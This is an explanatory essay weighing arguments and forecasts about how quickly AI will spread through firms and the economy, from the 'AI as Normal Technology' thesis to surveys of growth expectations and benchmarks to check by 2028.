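The best-known case for a long lag is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" for even technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

They first distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption comes next, then diffusion, the wider change in organisations, laws and habits that makes a product economically worthwhile. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't guarantee faster diffusion.

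A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. A later guide to the essay in the pair's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, says that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. But a company can sometimes remove such a delay quickly. Use of reasoning rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 and had ChatGPT choose the model automatically.

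The next premise is that AI can learn many kinds of work only through real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, compares AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, whose development goes back 20 years. Waymo had to learn from field trials. In one, cars crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at each other. If most work resembles driving more than chess, each improvement in AI has to wait until people have used the previous version widely. Programming and mathematics have turned out to be more like chess, but decisions such as whether to make a goodwill payment are more like driving.

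Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people limit how fast AI is adopted and spreads. People need time to learn to use it, and industries where mistakes are dangerous wait for a track record. The essay cites an estimate that Americans used generative AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours in August 2024. By mid-2026 the figure was 6.3%, so use had grown fast, by at least 80% in two years, but from a low base.

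The last premise matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that many limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan uses radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan doesn't think the reason is any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

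This premise does not always hold, because some outside limits depend on how good the AI is. An insurer has claims handlers check every draft because some are wrong. If errors became rare enough, it could check one in fifty without a change in the law. But a rule that doctors must sign every prescription would still apply however accurate the AI became.

### The November 2026 restatement

In their November restatement, Kapoor and colleagues still held that organisations set the pace. They expect capability to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in the 2025 guide that the field was nowhere close to this, and acknowledged that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened.

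The restatement also puts more emphasis on reform. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to remove bottlenecks, which critics of AI hype often only point out. If governments and professions can widen the bottlenecks, the delay depends partly on what they decide, which makes "decades" less of a prediction. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, accepts that diffusion is slow where safety is at stake but argues that the essay understates AI's impact.

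### The case for rapid diffusion

People who expect rapid diffusion think AI can help with its own adoption, unlike earlier technologies such as the electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it. As Sarma and colleagues describe this view, very capable systems might adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job.

An agent that worked through the same screens and files as a remote employee would need little special integration. In the insurer's hypothetical budget of $600,000, connecting systems, cleaning data and retraining staff cost $380,000. An agent that could use the existing software, and ring a customer to find out which of two addresses was right, might save most of that. The other $220,000 pays for security, testing and running the old and new systems side by side, and a sensible insurer wouldn't cut that much until it had seen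 the agent work. Such agents don't exist yet. In mid-2026, the best agent completed only about a fifth of a set of long computer tasks.

AI could also do some of the reorganising. With access to an insurer's records, an agent might find that a typical claim takes one hour of work and spends nine days waiting for a signature. It could propose raising the sum above which a supervisor has to sign, and estimate from last year's claims what that would have cost. Unlike the football cutters in Sialkot, the agent has no wages to protect, although the company selling it has an interest in what it recommends. Better analysis removes ignorance as a cause of inertia but leaves conflicts of interest, because the supervisor can still fight to keep her authority and her boss still has to decide.

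The remaining argument is that slow firms won't matter, because faster ones will take their customers.

### New firms in place of reformed ones

A new firm has no old procedures to replace. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studied American start-ups backed by venture capital, including some from the Y Combinator start-up programme, and compared those built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Investors valued the two groups about equally, which implies that the AI-native firms were worth roughly a third more per employee.

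That value reflects what investors expect, and investors were unusually keen on AI during these years. An AI-native firm with few staff and no profits can have a high valuation. Kim and Koning also find that start-ups keep their teams small mainly by building AI into what they sell, rather than by giving their staff AI tools. The result therefore supports the idea that AI makes different kinds of company possible, but doesn't show that those companies produce more.

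Other research finds that AI has encouraged people to start firms. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) reports that start-up formation was 20% higher in industries whose tasks are more exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that more exposed start-ups cut jobs, mostly junior ones, within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, and then became more productive and grew faster. New firms made up for the lost jobs, so total employment didn't change.

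More people launching products doesn't necessarily mean more of them succeed. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, examined more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present and rank new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT came out, especially those by people working alone, but teams continued to dominate the top ranks. The pattern is similar in the app stores, which have many more apps but no more users.

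Even a much better competitor takes time to change an industry. If AI-native insurers' market share started at 2% and grew by 50% a year, it would reach about 10% after four years and just over half after eight. If they needed half as many staff per claim as their older rivals, the industry would need only about 5% fewer staff per claim after four years. Older firms might copy them sooner, so competition could speed up the spread of AI even without newcomers replacing older firms.

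Existing firms are much better protected in some industries than in others. A translation agency or a small software company has little protection, because a newcomer needs no permission and customers can try the newcomer for one job. An insurer needs a licence and enough capital to pay claims after a bad storm, and AI reduces neither requirement. Customers may also prefer a life insurer that seems likely to be around to pay out in 20 years, and many insurance customers renew without looking at alternatives. In law and medicine, professional rules can keep an AI-native firm from offering the service at all. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, mention bans on legal advice from AI.

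A start-up can avoid some of these barriers by processing claims for licensed insurers instead of competing with them, but it then has to sell to the slow organisations it was supposed to replace.

### Limits outside the firm

Even if every firm used AI well, much work would still depend on the physical world or on someone's permission. The economist Eli Dourado has argued that AI may therefore do little for growth. He thinks rules are a bigger obstacle in housing, energy, transport and health care than a lack of clever analysis.

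The arithmetic that limits a software team also applies to a whole economy, and it implies that growth slows. If everything people consume takes equal amounts of two kinds of work, and AI makes one kind 20% more productive each year but can't help with the other, output per hour rises by 9% in the first year. In the eleventh, it rises by only 2.4%, because 86% of the remaining work is the kind that AI can't speed up. However long this continues, output per hour can't more than double.

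Economists call the underlying problem Baumol's cost disease. Goods that become easy to make get cheaper, and spending shifts towards those that don't. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that allowed for differences between industries and estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth. Industries with little AI could hold back overall productivity growth, according to the same study.

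The example depends on two assumptions. People have to want the two kinds of product in fixed proportions, but they might accept a smaller flat and more entertainment. AI also has to remain unable to do the second kind of work, and that would change if robots learned to build houses.

Most outside limits combine something physical with rules that people could change.

| | What is physical | What people could change |
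|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | A drug's effect over five years takes five years to observe | How much evidence regulators require, and how quickly they review it |
| Construction | Crews have to move and assemble materials | Permits, zoning and the number of appeals |
| Energy | Factories have to make turbines and transformers | Permission to build power lines and connect to them |
| Physical work | Somebody has to manufacture the robots | Rules on where robots and driverless vehicles may operate |

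If a drug takes three years to discover, six to test in clinical trials and one to get through review, instant discovery would still leave patients waiting seven years. Halving the review and recruiting volunteers a year faster would cut the wait to five and a half. AI could increase the number of new drugs much more than it shortens the wait for each one. If it found ten times as many promising drugs and hospitals had the patients and money to test them at once, many more would reach the market, but the increase would begin about seven years later.

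Kapoor and colleagues suggest looking for ways to test drugs faster, including by using computer simulation more. Better AI would help with simulation, which can replace part of a trial only if it predicts what happens in the body. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think societies shouldn't allow a rapid expansion of experiments on people, and the rules limiting those experiments may be worth keeping even if they could be changed.

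Bad rules can also last a long time. According to the 2025 guide, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. AI can design a better system, but airlines, unions and legislators have to agree to it.

Energy and chips limit how heavily people can use AI as well as what they can do with it. The median OpenAI researcher uses about $600,000 worth of AI a year at list prices. If all of America's roughly 160 million workers used that much, the annual bill would be $96 trillion, nearly three times the country's GDP. Use this heavy can't spread to everyone without far more computing power or far more efficient models, though prices will fall and few jobs need that much AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study by Karger and colleagues, notes that several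 economists expected modest growth partly because power plants and data centres take years to build.

Some gains may cancel out even where nothing blocks them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal services, where competition can turn higher productivity into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can file ten times as many motions, the judge has more to read and neither client is better off.

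### Forecasts of capability

The fastest forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say this milestone is reached roughly when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

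Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. They were right to revise their dates after such a large surprise, but the new dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate.

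AI that can automate all white-collar work will not necessarily do so. AI research is a special case, because the company that builds an AI researcher also uses it and needs nobody else's approval. An insurer, by contrast, would have to buy the system, test it and decide what to do with its staff. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 could therefore be right while most offices still looked much as they do now.

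The two kinds of forecast can also get mixed up. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue as a way of predicting when AI will replace programmers, although they preferred measures of how much AI speeds programmers up. If customers are slow to buy, a forecast based on revenue will make AI seem less capable than it is.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, according to Karger and colleagues. For that to happen, employers would have to replace workers with AI on an enormous scale by about 2030, so he was predicting rapid diffusion as well as rapid progress. Kapoor and colleagues cite one of his essays as an example of AI executives predicting that a century of progress will fit into a few years. They object that people who make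 such predictions often ignore organisational and legal obstacles.

### Forecasts of growth

Karger and colleagues separated people's beliefs about AI progress from their beliefs about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public. Each person forecast American economic growth, both without a set assumption about AI and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

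| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. They might raise that estimate after AI's advances in 2026, but even if they became certain of rapid progress, their median growth forecast for 2025–29 would rise by less than a percentage point. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they differ on what very capable AI would do to the economy, not because they differ on how soon they expect it.

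The economists most often justified their modest forecasts by pointing to slow and uneven diffusion. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some expected that if AI progressed rapidly, many people would stop working, which would reduce growth.

Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030, since much of that period would pass before the most capable AI arrived. It is a weaker reason for the 3.5% forecast for 2045–49, because by then firms would have had at least 15 years to adapt to machines that do most work as cheaply as people. Karger and colleagues describe theoretical models in which AI that automates both production and research makes growth accelerate without obvious limit. Those models may underestimate the remaining bottlenecks, but 3.5% seems low unless the bottlenecks last a very long time. The economists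 were unsure, and their typical range for growth in 2045–49 was 1% to 7%.

The results of a later survey seem more optimistic. The Financial Times asked 94 economists about AI in October, and *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that 54% expected it to bring significant gains to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years. These results are hard to compare, though, because an economist who expects half a percentage point of extra growth might well call that significant.

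Forecasts for the next year or so are mostly about the construction boom. 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026) reports that large banks expect American growth to slow from 2.6% this year to between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, mainly because growth in AI investment has peaked. Goldman Sachs's chief US economist, David Mericle, does not expect larger effects on jobs before 2028. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a December survey of macroeconomists in which the most common forecast for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later, with a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause.

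### What to check by the end of 2028

GDP is a poor test of diffusion while the building boom affects it so much. Output per hour is a better test but not a conclusive one, because it can rise for other reasons. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. If AI is responsible for a rise in output per hour, workers' reported time savings should rise too.

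In the figures below, the slow case continues last year's trend, and the rapid case assumes time savings large enough to double productivity growth on their own. Neither side has committed to these figures.

| United States | Latest figure | If diffusion stays slow | If diffusion becomes rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time saved with AI | 2.2% (spring 2026) | About 3% by spring 2028 | About 10% by spring 2028 |
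| Annual growth in output per hour | 2.1% (autumn 2026) | About 2% in 2028 | 4% or more in 2028 |

Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that the world in 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025". The AI Futures Project's prediction is easier to check, because it depends on whether AI companies still want human researchers at the end of 2027.

The two predictions should be judged separately. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027 and office workers still save only 3% of their time a year later, that will be good evidence that something other than AI capability limits the speed of diffusion. If the AI researchers don't arrive, slow growth will be weak evidence about how quickly firms could have used them.

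Some people have bet on a much larger effect. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether real US GDP per person will rise by at least 15% in one year by the end of 2033. The increase has to be above the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, or a 20% chance.
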